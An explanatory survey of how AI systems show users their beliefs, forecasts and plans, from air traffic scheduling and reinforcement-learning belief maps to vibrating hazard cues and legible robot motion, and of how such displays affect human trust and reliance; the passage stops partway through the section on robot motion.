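# How AI systems show users their beliefs, predictions and intentions, and what this does to trust

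## Beliefs, intentions, trust and reliance

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that gives advice or takes actions relies on estimates of the current situation and forecasts of what will happen, and it usually follows a plan. Most of this is hidden inside the software, but designers show parts of it in forms such as signal lights, paths drawn on a screen, percentages, dashboards or written reasoning, so that the person responsible can judge when to let the system continue and when to intervene. A display can fail by misrepresenting the estimates the system acts on, or by making people more willing to accept the system's outputs without making them better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

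In air traffic control, for example, a scheduling program proposes that incoming flight QF001 reduce speed and land at 19:00. The controller can pass this instruction to the pilot or override it. Whether the instruction makes sense depends on the wind along the approach and on when the aircraft would arrive if nobody intervened. The program has figures for both, but the screen shows only the instruction, so the controller has to decide without them.

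### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used air traffic management to explain a design for software agents, which are programs that sense their surroundings and choose actions. The design keeps beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) separate. These terms come from psychology, but a belief in this sense may be only a variable or a database entry.

Beliefs represent the state of the environment, and the program revises them after each observation. An airport system needs them because aircraft report the wind only at certain places and times, so the program has to maintain an estimate of the wind elsewhere and between reports. Rao and Georgeff distinguish beliefs from knowledge because a belief can be false, for instance if a sensor is less accurate than its designers assumed. Desires are the objectives, together with their payoffs, and they can conflict.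 For example, it may not be possible to land QF001 at 19:00, land QF003 at 19:01 and also get the most traffic through the runway. An intention is the program's currently chosen course of action.

Rao and Georgeff argue that a program should store its choice as an intention so that it doesn't have to reconsider everything at each step. If it did, it would still be calculating when conditions such as the wind changed. But if it ran every plan to the end, it would sometimes carry out a plan whose reasons no longer held. Storing the intention lets the program keep to its plan and reconsider only when something significant happens.

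In this scheme, Rao and Georgeff represent the future as a branching tree. Some forks are options open to the program and others are events outside its control, with a probability for each outcome. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen along these branches, including the results of the program's own actions. The scheme has no separate component for predictions, and a prediction changes whenever the program's beliefs change.

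### How one observation changes a belief state

A belief state is the system's current estimate of how things are, often in the form of a probability for each possible situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scheduling program distinguishes only two situations: a strong headwind along the approach (probability 0.3) and a light one (0.7). One aircraft then reports a strong headwind at a single spot. Such a report is likely when the wind is strong throughout (0.8), but a local gust can also produce it when the wind is generally light (0.2). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

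P(strong | report) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Out of 100 such evenings, 30 have a strong wind, and the report appears on 24 of them. The other 70 have a light wind, and the report appears on 14 of those. So 24 of the 38 reports, or 63%, come from evenings with a strong wind.

The prediction changes with the belief. If QF001, at its present speed, would arrive at 18:57 in a light headwind and at 19:02 in a strong one, the average forecast before the report is 18:58:30. That is too early for a 19:00 slot, so slowing the aircraft is reasonable. After the report, the average is almost exactly 19:00, and slowing the aircraft would probably make it late.

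Whether the program then keeps the instruction depends on how firmly it holds to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which rejects any change of belief that conflicts with its plan, and a single-minded agent, which accepts the new belief and drops the plan. A controller who sees only "reduce speed" cannot tell which kind of program she is working with, or whether the wind report has reached it. Adding a line with the estimated wind and the forecast arrival would let her notice that the reason for the instruction no longer applied.

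That holds only if the line comes from the numbers the program acts on. Rao and Georgeff's formal logic reduces probabilities to yes or no: an agent either believes a proposition or does not. If such a system displayed a percentage, the figure would have to come from somewhere else. The difficulty is greater with neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and have no variable labelled "wind" for a programmer to print.

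### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

How the controller regards the program is separate from whether she passes its instruction on. Lee and See's widely cited 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting, checking or overriding an output. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may trust her own skill more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds the opposite case, in which people must rely on a system they have little trust in.

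Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See acknowledged that this was the most widely used definition at the time, but argued that treating trust as an intention or a behaviour mixes the effects of trust with those of workload and self-confidence.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record and how reliably and predictably it serves the operator's goals. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. For the controller, performance would be how accurate earlier arrival forecasts were, process would be how the program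 combines scattered wind reports, and purpose would be whether anyone designed it for conditions such as an evening with a runway closed. A display of the belief state or the current plan mostly gives information about process. But Lee and See point out that people infer one of these from another, so a display that makes the method look sensible may raise trust in the results without offering any evidence about them.

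Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability; a person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is whether a person's trust varies by function and moment or applies to the system as a whole. Both matter when someone supervises a system case by case. A controller who correctly judges a program to be 80% reliable has well-calibrated trust on average but still doesn't know which fifth of its instructions to override.

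People have relied on automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the first case misuse of automation and the second disuse. Researchers who study AI advice mostly use the terms overreliance, for accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, for rejecting it when it is right.

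### Accepting and rejecting advice

Where a system makes separate suggestions, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Suggestion is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision, if the user's own answer is right |

In a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) present much the same table. They count letting a system's plan run as accepting it. They call accepting right advice a hit and accepting wrong advice a false alarm, terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Their table has an extra row for users who reject wrong advice and then make a mistake of their own, which can happen whenever a task has more than two possible answers.

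An invented example shows why the cells matter. A system makes 100 suggestions on yes-or-no questions, and 80 are right. At first the user accepts 60 of the right suggestions and 10 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 10 wrong ones, so she makes 60 + 10 = 70 correct decisions. Her employer then adds one of two displays.

| | Accepts, of 80 right | Accepts, of 20 wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
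| No display | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) | 70 |
| Display A | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| Display B | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 72 + 16 = 88 |

With display A, the user accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate. She told them apart better with no display. Her score still rises because she accepts more suggestions and the system is right four times in five. She would score 80 by accepting every suggestion without reading it.

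*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this separation. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, treats the ability to tell cases apart separately, and measures the loss from each against what a rational decision-maker would achieve in the same task. In the example, the user of display A falls six decisions short of 80 because she doesn't follow the recommendations often enough. To get beyond 80, she would have to know which recommendations to reject, and display A doesn't help her do that.

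*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a close counterpart to Display A. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's model GPT-5.1. Each person saw 16 listings, which the researchers had chosen so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some participants saw only an overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict from the photographs and one from the technical specifications, and half of each group also got short explanations. Participants with the fullest display decided correctly in 66.9% of trials, compared with 61.8% for the barest, but they also accepted wrong advice in more trials (16.1% compared with 14.1%). They accepted 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8% with the barest display, and 64.6% of the wrong advice, up from 56.2%, so the gap between the two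 acceptance rates grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

Showing people the two separate verdicts had most of its effect when the verdicts agreed. In those trials, people who could see them rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who could not, even though the advice was right just as often when the verdicts disagreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions, although the researchers had expected it to act as a warning. The evidence is limited because the 2.2-percentage-point gain in accuracy from showing the separate verdicts alone was not statistically significant, and all the wrong advice came from just 16 listings.

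The display also may not reflect what the system based its advice on. Mishra and colleagues obtained each of the two verdicts from a separate call to the model, then produced the overall advice with another call that used the photographs and specifications but not the verdicts. Participants may well have thought the verdicts were steps towards the advice.

### What a trust rating leaves out

Suppose researchers compare displays A and B using only a questionnaire. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, the Human-Computer Trust Scale. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 5 on the system's competence, its benevolence, the risks they perceive and the legal or other safeguards around it, and the mean is the trust score. Both groups have seen more of the system and now accept more of its suggestions, so both scores might rise from 3.4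 to 4.0. Users of A can't know about the 18 errors they let through unless somebody gives them the right answers afterwards. The score also covers the system as a whole, so it doesn't show which suggestions people accept, which is where A and B differ.

A higher trust score is not necessarily better, either. Beltrão and colleagues hold that trust should generally be moderate to high, and that the answer "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. To find out which scores go with which descriptions, they surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for law enforcement and 227 about biometric payment. Respondents watched a short video and did not use the systems, so the resulting ranges link scores to descriptions but not to how well the technology works.

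In 2014, Chen and colleagues defined agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator grasp an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning, and proposed a three-level model of the information this requires. They argued that showing more about an unreliable system should make the operator trust it less. Trust should end up low for an unreliable system, moderate for a somewhat unreliable one and high only for a perfectly reliable one. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable a system is before they can tell whether a rise in trust ratings is an improvement.

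Early experiments on transparency show that trust ratings are hard to interpret by themselves. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five of these experiments in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* and found inconsistent effects on trust. In one, ratings rose only when the display included the agent's uncertainty. In another, showing the agent's reasoning raised them, but showing its uncertainty did not. By the principle of Chen and colleagues, neither result counts for or against a display until it is compared with the agent's reliability. People's descriptions of themselves can also be misleading. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

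### Measuring reliance

To tell display A from display B, researchers need a record of individual decisions on cases where they know the right answer and the system is sometimes wrong. Even then, the result depends on the measure they choose. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that aimed to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and by that measure display A is an improvement. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and by that measure A beats B, 90 to 76. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that appropriate reliance requires both using helpful advice and setting aside unhelpful advice. If a study measures only overreliance, a display that leads users to reject all advice would get a perfect score.

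Researchers also disagree about whether it is overreliance when a person and a system make the same mistake independently. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view that counts any final acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. A newer approach, which they trace to Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, excludes these cases because the advice changed nothing. It requires users to answer before they see the advice, and then lets them switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the remaining outcomes, which give two rates. One is how often users who started out right keep their answer against wrong advice rather than give it up. The other is how often users who started out wrong adopt right advice rather than refuse it.

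Twenty of the 22 studies asked people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice, but many working systems show advice without asking for one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need first answers. It finds the share of people in a control group without AI who disagreed with what the AI would have recommended, then uses the results from the group with advice to infer how many people changed their minds.

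Counts like these can overturn assumptions about which error is more common. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering teams, people underrelied on AI in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped and overrelied on it in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10%, which fits the used-car result that people treat agreement as proof.

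Some studies do not measure behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chat interface for industrial tasks, measures intended reliance, meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system for later decisions. Like a trust score, this prediction of one's own behaviour cannot separate A from B. The behavioural studies have other weaknesses. Of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 relied on lay participants or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and seven used simulated AI instead of a working system.

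## Reading out what a learning agent expects to happen

Unlike the scheduling program in the air traffic example, many agents that learn by trial and error store no separate forecasts that a designer could print. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy (the rule for picking an action in each situation, or state) to collect more reward. Many of these agents keep one number for each available action, and a designer can't tell from that number what the agent expects to happen after the action.

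### Two futures with the same value

This number, the Q-value, estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ is the reward one step later. Suppose a warehouse robot with a discount factor of 0.9 can turn left or right. If it turns left, it collects a reward of 9 after one step, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If it turns right, it collects a reward of 10 after two steps, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. A supervisor who sees "left 8.1, right 8.1" can't tell where either route leads or how long it takes. If one of the values depended on an aisle that was now blocked, she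 couldn't tell that from the screen either.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe a problem they call value ambiguity. In their example, an agent starts at a fork where either branch can earn an undiscounted reward of 2. Both branches are optimal and have the same Q-value, so that value alone doesn't show which one the agent will take. They conclude that no method applied after training can guarantee a correct account of the future an agent expects, so the agent has to record this information while it learns.

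The proof concerns only what one can work out from Q-values. It does not cover information elsewhere in a neural network, and one can still run the trained agent in a simulator to see where it goes. Yau and colleagues compare their method with such simulations. A simulation shows what the agent will do, but they wanted to know which futures had contributed to its Q-values during training. The two can differ when the agent learned from poor data.

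### Belief maps

Their solution is a second table, the belief map H(s, a). For every pair of state and action, it records the expected number of times the agent will reach that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. For the robot's left turn, the map holds 1 for the turn itself and 0.9 for the pick-up at the near shelf. For the right turn, it holds 1 for the turn, 0.9 for the aisle and 0.81 for the pick-up at the far shelf. Multiplying each pick-up entry by its reward gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the left turn and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the right, so the two turns have equal values even though their maps show different routes.

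The entries are not probabilities. A visit that is certain to happen two steps from now has an entry of 0.81, and a state the agent passes through several times can have an entry above 1.

The agent learns the map alongside its Q-values. In Q-learning, a standard method, each step of experience changes one Q-value, and Yau and colleagues add a matching change to the map:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

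H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in that state. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 at the current state-action pair and zeros everywhere else. The second rule has the same form as the first, with this table in place of the reward.

Suppose α is 0.5 and all entries start at zero. The first time the robot picks up an item at the near shelf, the Q-value of that pick-up rises to 4.5 and its map entry rises to 0.5. On the next trip, the Q-value of turning left becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 4.5 = 2.025, and the near-shelf entry in the map for turning left becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Multiplying 0.225 by the reward of 9 also gives 2.025, so the two tables already match even though both are still far from their final values.

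Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this agreement, which they call consistency, holds after every update. The tables have to start at zero because an empty map implies a value of zero, which then matches the initial Q-values. Each update preserves the agreement because the same rule changes both tables. If the near-shelf entry had started at a random 0.3, the map would have implied a value of 2.7 while the Q-value was 0. Further learning shrinks such a gap, but until it closes, the map misstates what the Q-values are based on. The proof also requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action. In blackjack, the reward also depends on the dealer's random hand, so the researchers had to add separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

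Consistency means the map also reproduces the agent's mistakes. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past hands. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, as its map showed, it overestimated its chance of going bust. In another test, an agent drove a taxi around a small grid. The maps for its best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value, so value ambiguity can occur in ordinary training as well as in constructed examples.

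The guarantee does not extend to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the tables. A second network then produces the map, and both networks start from random numbers. Yau and colleagues found the resulting maps informative but warn that a wrong one could lead people to think the agent has an intention it does not have, and even to misplace blame after an accident. Full maps also get large. Their pole-balancing task has 162 states and two actions, which makes 324 Q-values, and a full map for all of them has 324 × 324 = 104,976 entries. The researchers say the method suits problems with few states that are easy to draw. They checked their maps against the Q-values, which does not show whether an ordinary user could read one.

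### Showing when rewards are due

Splitting the value by time instead of by place gives a smaller display. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) change the network so that it outputs a list of the next N expected rewards, plus one figure for all later rewards. For the warehouse robot, the list would be 0, 8.1, 0 for the left turn and 0, 0, 8.1 for the right. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest or down along a row of coins. The two Q-values, 3.26 and 3.52, are similar, but the lists show one large reward four steps away for the chest and four small rewards in a row for the coins.

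The agent chooses its action by adding up the list, so the display and the decision use the same numbers and are more closely linked than a separate network for the belief map allows. The list cannot be calculated from an existing Q-value, but Towers and colleagues retrained published Atari game agents to produce it and report little loss in performance. The forecast then describes the retrained agent, not the original. It also doesn't show where the rewards are. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) applies a similar split to events as well as rewards, and can divide each step's reward into components.

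In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) tested whether information about value estimates helps people judge an agent. The agents played the Atari game Amidar and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but they played erratically when the researchers removed an enemy. The display plotted how far the agent's value estimates were from the rewards it later collected, and how much the current scene differed from anything in its training. It also showed how well the agent would do if the scene changed slightly.

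Eighteen people took part, some with this display and some with only the game. Those with the display gave higher trust ratings (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.60). The difference is described as significant in the abstract, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = .058). Acceptance ratings were significantly higher with the display (4.02, compared with 2.67), but the acceptance questions were about whether the interface was useful, so a high score doesn't mean that people relied on the agent. The display hardly improved participants' predictions of how well each agent would do in 36 still scenes. The display could not have worked live in this form, because measuring the error in a value estimate meant playing the game to its end first.

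### Images from a world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent can then practise on simulated experience, and a designer can use the same model to show a user the predicted result of each action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) argues that a simulated future isn't enough when an agent has done something unexpected. The user already knows which action she wanted and can guess its result, but she doesn't know why the agent chose a different one.

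The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order. Given the state the user wanted to reach and the action leading to it, this model generates an image of the state that should have come before. Comparing that image with the real scene shows what was missing or out of place. A user who can't retrain the agent might then move an object to get the behaviour she wants.

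Seventy people watched videos of a virtual robot failing to make coffee in a game-like kitchen with invented recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to pick the right object and verb from lists that allowed 16 combinations. Everyone also saw four snapshots, and 37 people saw a generated image beside each one.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
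|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The groups took about the same time, and the group with images reported a lower mental workload. The effect is large, but the task suited the display unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so the generated images resembled the kitchen before the tampering. Participants then had to say what had been tampered with. An agent trained in varied surroundings would have no single expected scene to show. Participants also did not have to predict the robot's next action or fix the kitchen.

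Trust ratings also rose, although participants had seen the robot fail in every scenario. This would be a bad sign under Chen and colleagues' principle that more information about an unreliable system should lower trust in it. But the ratings are hard to interpret because at least one statement in the questionnaire referred to "the tool". Some participants may have been rating the error report, which had become more useful, rather than the robot.

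The images are also less directly connected to the robot's decisions than the list of rewards is to the drone's. The reverse model learns from the same data as the agent's world model, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. To confirm an explanation, one would have to put the agent in the generated scene and see whether it took the action the user wanted.

### Turning a prediction into a vibration

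All these methods try to interpret a value that the agent learned for its own use. A designer can also decide in advance what the user needs to know and train a predictor for that. In *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022) do this with general value functions. These are value estimates in which any measurable signal, called the cumulant, can replace the reward.

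The choice of signal and discount determines what the function predicts. If the signal is 1 while a hazard is present and 0 otherwise, the prediction is a discounted total of the hazard to come, so it rises as the hazard approaches. If the signal is 1 at every step and the sum stops when the hazard begins, the prediction is the number of steps left, so it counts down. A countdown of 3 is easy to interpret, but a value of the rising prediction is ambiguous, because a distant hazard that is certain can produce the same value as a nearer one that is only likely.

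The predictor learns while it runs. It describes the present moment with a set of features, in this case a row of switches of which one is on at a time, depending on how long ago the last hazard ended. Each switch has a weight, and the prediction V is the weight of the switch that is currently on. The TD(λ) method, a form of temporal-difference learning, corrects the weights at every step:

δ = C + γV(next) − V(now)

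e ← γλe + x

w ← w + αδe

The error δ compares the old prediction with the signal C that has just arrived plus the discounted new prediction. The vector x marks the active switch. The trace e is a fading record of which switches were on recently, and λ controls how quickly it fades. The last line changes each weight w by the error multiplied by the learning rate α and by that switch's trace.

Suppose the prediction is 4, no hazard arrives, and the next prediction is 6. With the settings that the researchers later used with a human partner (α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.99), the error is 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, so a switch with a trace of 1 gains 0.1 × 1.94 = 0.194. A switch that was on for only one step, ten steps earlier, has a trace of about 0.82 and gains about 0.16. The trace allows one event to correct the predictions for the moments leading up to it, without many repetitions.

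A controller in the user's hand then vibrates while the prediction is above a fixed threshold of 10. With steps of 8 milliseconds and a hazard lasting four seconds, a perfectly accurate prediction would reach 10 about 1.8 seconds before the hazard. Butcher and colleagues call the scheme Pavlovian signalling, after Pavlov's dogs, because the prediction is learned but the response to it is fixed. The user never sees the number, so they can't tell whether a late vibration means that the predictor hasn't learned enough or that its designer set the threshold too high.

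### The Frost Hollow pilot

The researchers built a game, the Frost Hollow, in which a player collects heat by standing in a warm spot and has to step away before a cold wind blows. In a simplified version with seven positions, the player was a learning program. It earned nothing without a predictor to warn it of the wind. When it had one, it scored almost as much as it did with warnings from a program that knew exactly when the wind would come. How the predictor represented time made little difference.

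In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) replaced the learning program with a person in a virtual reality headset. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pilot more fully. The player needed almost 27 seconds in the warm spot to fill a heat gauge before he could bank a point. The wind usually came sooner, and 200 milliseconds in it emptied the gauge, so to earn any points he had to leave the spot before the wind hit and then return. Irregular birdsong and background wind noise made it harder to count the seconds.

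Each gust of wind lasted four seconds, and the researchers varied the calm between gusts in three ways. In the fixed condition, the calm stayed the same length throughout a trial. In the drifting condition, it changed by up to two seconds from one gust to the next. In the random condition, it lasted anywhere from 12 to 22 seconds.

The player worked with one of two agents or with none. Both agents used the same learning rule and threshold, and began every trial with no knowledge. They differed only in how their switches divided the time since the last gust. The bit cascade moved to a new switch every half-second, while the tile-coded trace used switches that covered longer and longer stretches as time passed. During a four-second gust, the cascade agent ran through about eight switches and had to learn a weight for each. The trace agent had only a few switches for the same period, so each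 received many corrections.

Because of the pandemic, the only participant was a member of the research team, a 40-year-old man who knew the algorithms well. He completed 90 trials in ten sessions over a month. Each session had nine five-minute trials, one for each combination of timing condition and partner. The team randomized the order and didn't tell him which agent he had. Other members analysed the results, and he saw none of the data until they had finished.

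He needed at least 0.89 seconds of warning to walk clear, not counting his reaction time. In the fixed condition, the trace agent gave reliably useful cues after the second gust, but the cascade agent did so only after the sixth or seventh. A five-minute trial has about 15 gusts, so the cascade agent's cues came too late for nearly half of the trial. Once the cascade agent had learned, its predictions were more accurate than the trace agent's.

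The number of points he banked did not differ significantly between partners in any condition. In the fixed condition, the wind hit him less with either agent than with no agent. In the random condition, it hit him less with the trace agent than with the cascade agent or no agent, but he also spent less time in the warm spot with the trace agent, so he was safer but gained less heat.

With the trace agent, he nearly always waited for the vibration cue before moving; in the fixed condition, he began doing so at about the second or third gust. With the cascade agent in the fixed condition, he kept to his own timing for the whole trial, even after its cues had become useful. Brenneis and colleagues suggest that early experience with an agent may shape trust in it, and that how fast the agent learns may matter more for trust than how accurate it eventually becomes.

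There are other explanations. When a cue comes late, a person will often leave before it whether or not he trusts it. By the seventh evenly spaced gust, the participant had also had time to learn the rhythm and may no longer have needed help. Pilarski and colleagues did not measure trust directly but relied on notes he wrote after each session. Since every session included both agents, they could not link his remarks to either one.

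His notes show how a person can rely on an agent before trusting it. He wrote that he let the agent handle the timing earlier than he should have, because counting was tiring. Sometimes he panicked when he realized he had stopped counting without deciding to. He took a risk and banked a point between the cue and the gust 14 times, 13 of them with the trace agent. The trace agent also gave more warning than he needed, which left him time to try, so these risks don't necessarily show strong trust.

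A pilot with one participant can establish some of this. The gusts did not depend on what the player did, so the figures for how fast each agent learned would be the same for any player. Ten repetitions of each combination can also reveal consistent differences in this man's behaviour. However, the significance tests compare his sessions with one another, so they do not measure how much people vary. He was also an expert who checked his own counting against cues that came too late, which he could do only because he knew how the agent kept time. For a larger study, Brenneis and colleagues recommend direct measures of trust, participants with varied experience, and a comparison with an agent that has already finished learning, which would show how much of the effect comes from watching an agent learn.

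### Early errors and the order of experience

A simple model makes the suggestion about early experience testable. Suppose a person's trust in an agent is the success rate she expects from it, and she estimates this by counting:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α (no longer the learning rate) is one plus the number of successes so far, and β is one plus the number of failures. Trust starts at 1/2. The formula applies Bayes' rule to an unknown success rate, treating every rate as equally likely at first.

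The formula contains only totals, so the order of events does not affect the result. After six failed cues and nine successful ones, trust always ends at 10/17, or 0.59. It first drops to 1/8 if all the failures come first, or rises to 10/11 if they all come last. In this model, early errors can lower trust for a while, but the model cannot explain why two agents with identical records would end up with different levels of trust.

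Changing the model helps only if the change makes order matter in the right direction.

| How the person counts | Trust at the end, failures first | Trust at the end, failures last |
|---|---|---|
| Every event counts equally | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Each failure counts as 1.5 failures | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Old counts shrink by 20% before each new event | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Each event counts 20% less than the one before | 0.31 | 0.78 |

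Giving failures extra weight lowers trust, but their order still has no effect. If old experience fades, order matters, but people forgive early errors. Only the last rule, which gives first impressions the most weight, produces a lasting penalty for failing early. A similar penalty could arise without this weighting if people stopped paying attention to an agent after its first failures and never noticed that it had improved.

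The Frost Hollow results can't be used to choose between these rules, because the two agents' records differed in more than order. If the cascade agent gave six late cues and nine useful ones, and the trace agent gave two late cues and 13 useful ones, plain counting predicts trust of 0.59 in the cascade agent and 0.82 in the trace agent. A person with no special sensitivity to early errors would also have trusted the trace agent more.

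Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, summarizes some related research on robots. According to Kalluri, a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that failures lower trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. That figure needs checking against the original, since Kalluri gives the number of studies as 69 in one place and 142 in another. Even if it is right, it corresponds to the second row of the table, where order has no effect. Kalluri also cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, explanations, denials and promises all failed to fully restore a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. This suggests that damage can last, but it doesn't separate early violations from late ones. In an experiment by Desai and colleagues, also reported by Kalluri, operators matched their trust to a robot's reliability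 within about 20 interactions. If that held for the Frost Hollow, a trial with 15 gusts might end before a bad first impression had worn off.

Kalluri's own results come from simulated people who follow programmed rules, not from observations of real people. In one scenario, those rules gave the highest trust score, 73.2, to the least successful robot, whose team completed only 33.4% of its tasks.

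A direct test would give every participant an agent that fails the same number of times, early for some participants and late for others, and then ends with the same run of correct cues. Researchers would need to record both whether participants act on those last cues and how much they say they trust the agent, because the Frost Hollow participant started relying on his agents before he trusted them.

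## Showing where a robot or vehicle will move

The Frost Hollow player needed a vibrating controller because he had no other reliable way to know when the wind would come, but people can often guess where a robot is going from its first movements. Designers can plan those movements to make the guess easier, or draw the planned path where people will see it.

### Guessing a goal from a path

Suppose a robot arm reaches towards a table with two cups on it, A and B. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled how a person watching such an arm infers its goal. They started from the principle of rational action, which holds that observers expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Every path has a cost, such as its length. The observer considers a goal likelier the less the path so far departs from the cheapest route to it:

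P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G − cheapest cost from start to G])

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the arm moved. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The part in square brackets is the detour, the extra cost of the robot's movement if G is its goal.

Say each cup is at a cost of 10 from the start. The arm has followed a path of cost 5, and from where it is now, 5.5 remains to A and 7 to B. A trip to A would cost 10.5 in total, a detour of 0.5. A trip to B would cost 12, a detour of 2. If the observer had no preference at first, then:

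P(A) = exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + exp(−2)) = 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135) ≈ 0.82

The 82% figure also depends on the observer's prior beliefs and the units of cost. An observer who initially thought B four times as likely as A would now give A only 53%. Counting the same costs in half-units would double every cost and raise A's share from 82% to 95%. A designer therefore has to fit the scale to real people's judgements before the percentages mean much.

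### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan and colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which matches what a person who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets a person who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and correctly. They model the expected path as the most efficient one, and their experiments supported the model's prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates the conflict with two targets side by side. A straight path to one target is efficient but ambiguous at first, because it also leads roughly towards the other. A path that curves away from the other target early is longer but easier to interpret.

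The path in the cup example is a curve of this kind. If cost is distance across a flat table, we can compare this path with other paths to A after the arm has travelled 5 units along each.

| Path | Remaining to A | Remaining to B | Whole trip to A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 5 | 5.7 | 10 | 67% |
| Curved away from B | 5.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 82% |
| Turned sharply away from B | 8 | 9.9 | 13 | 87% |

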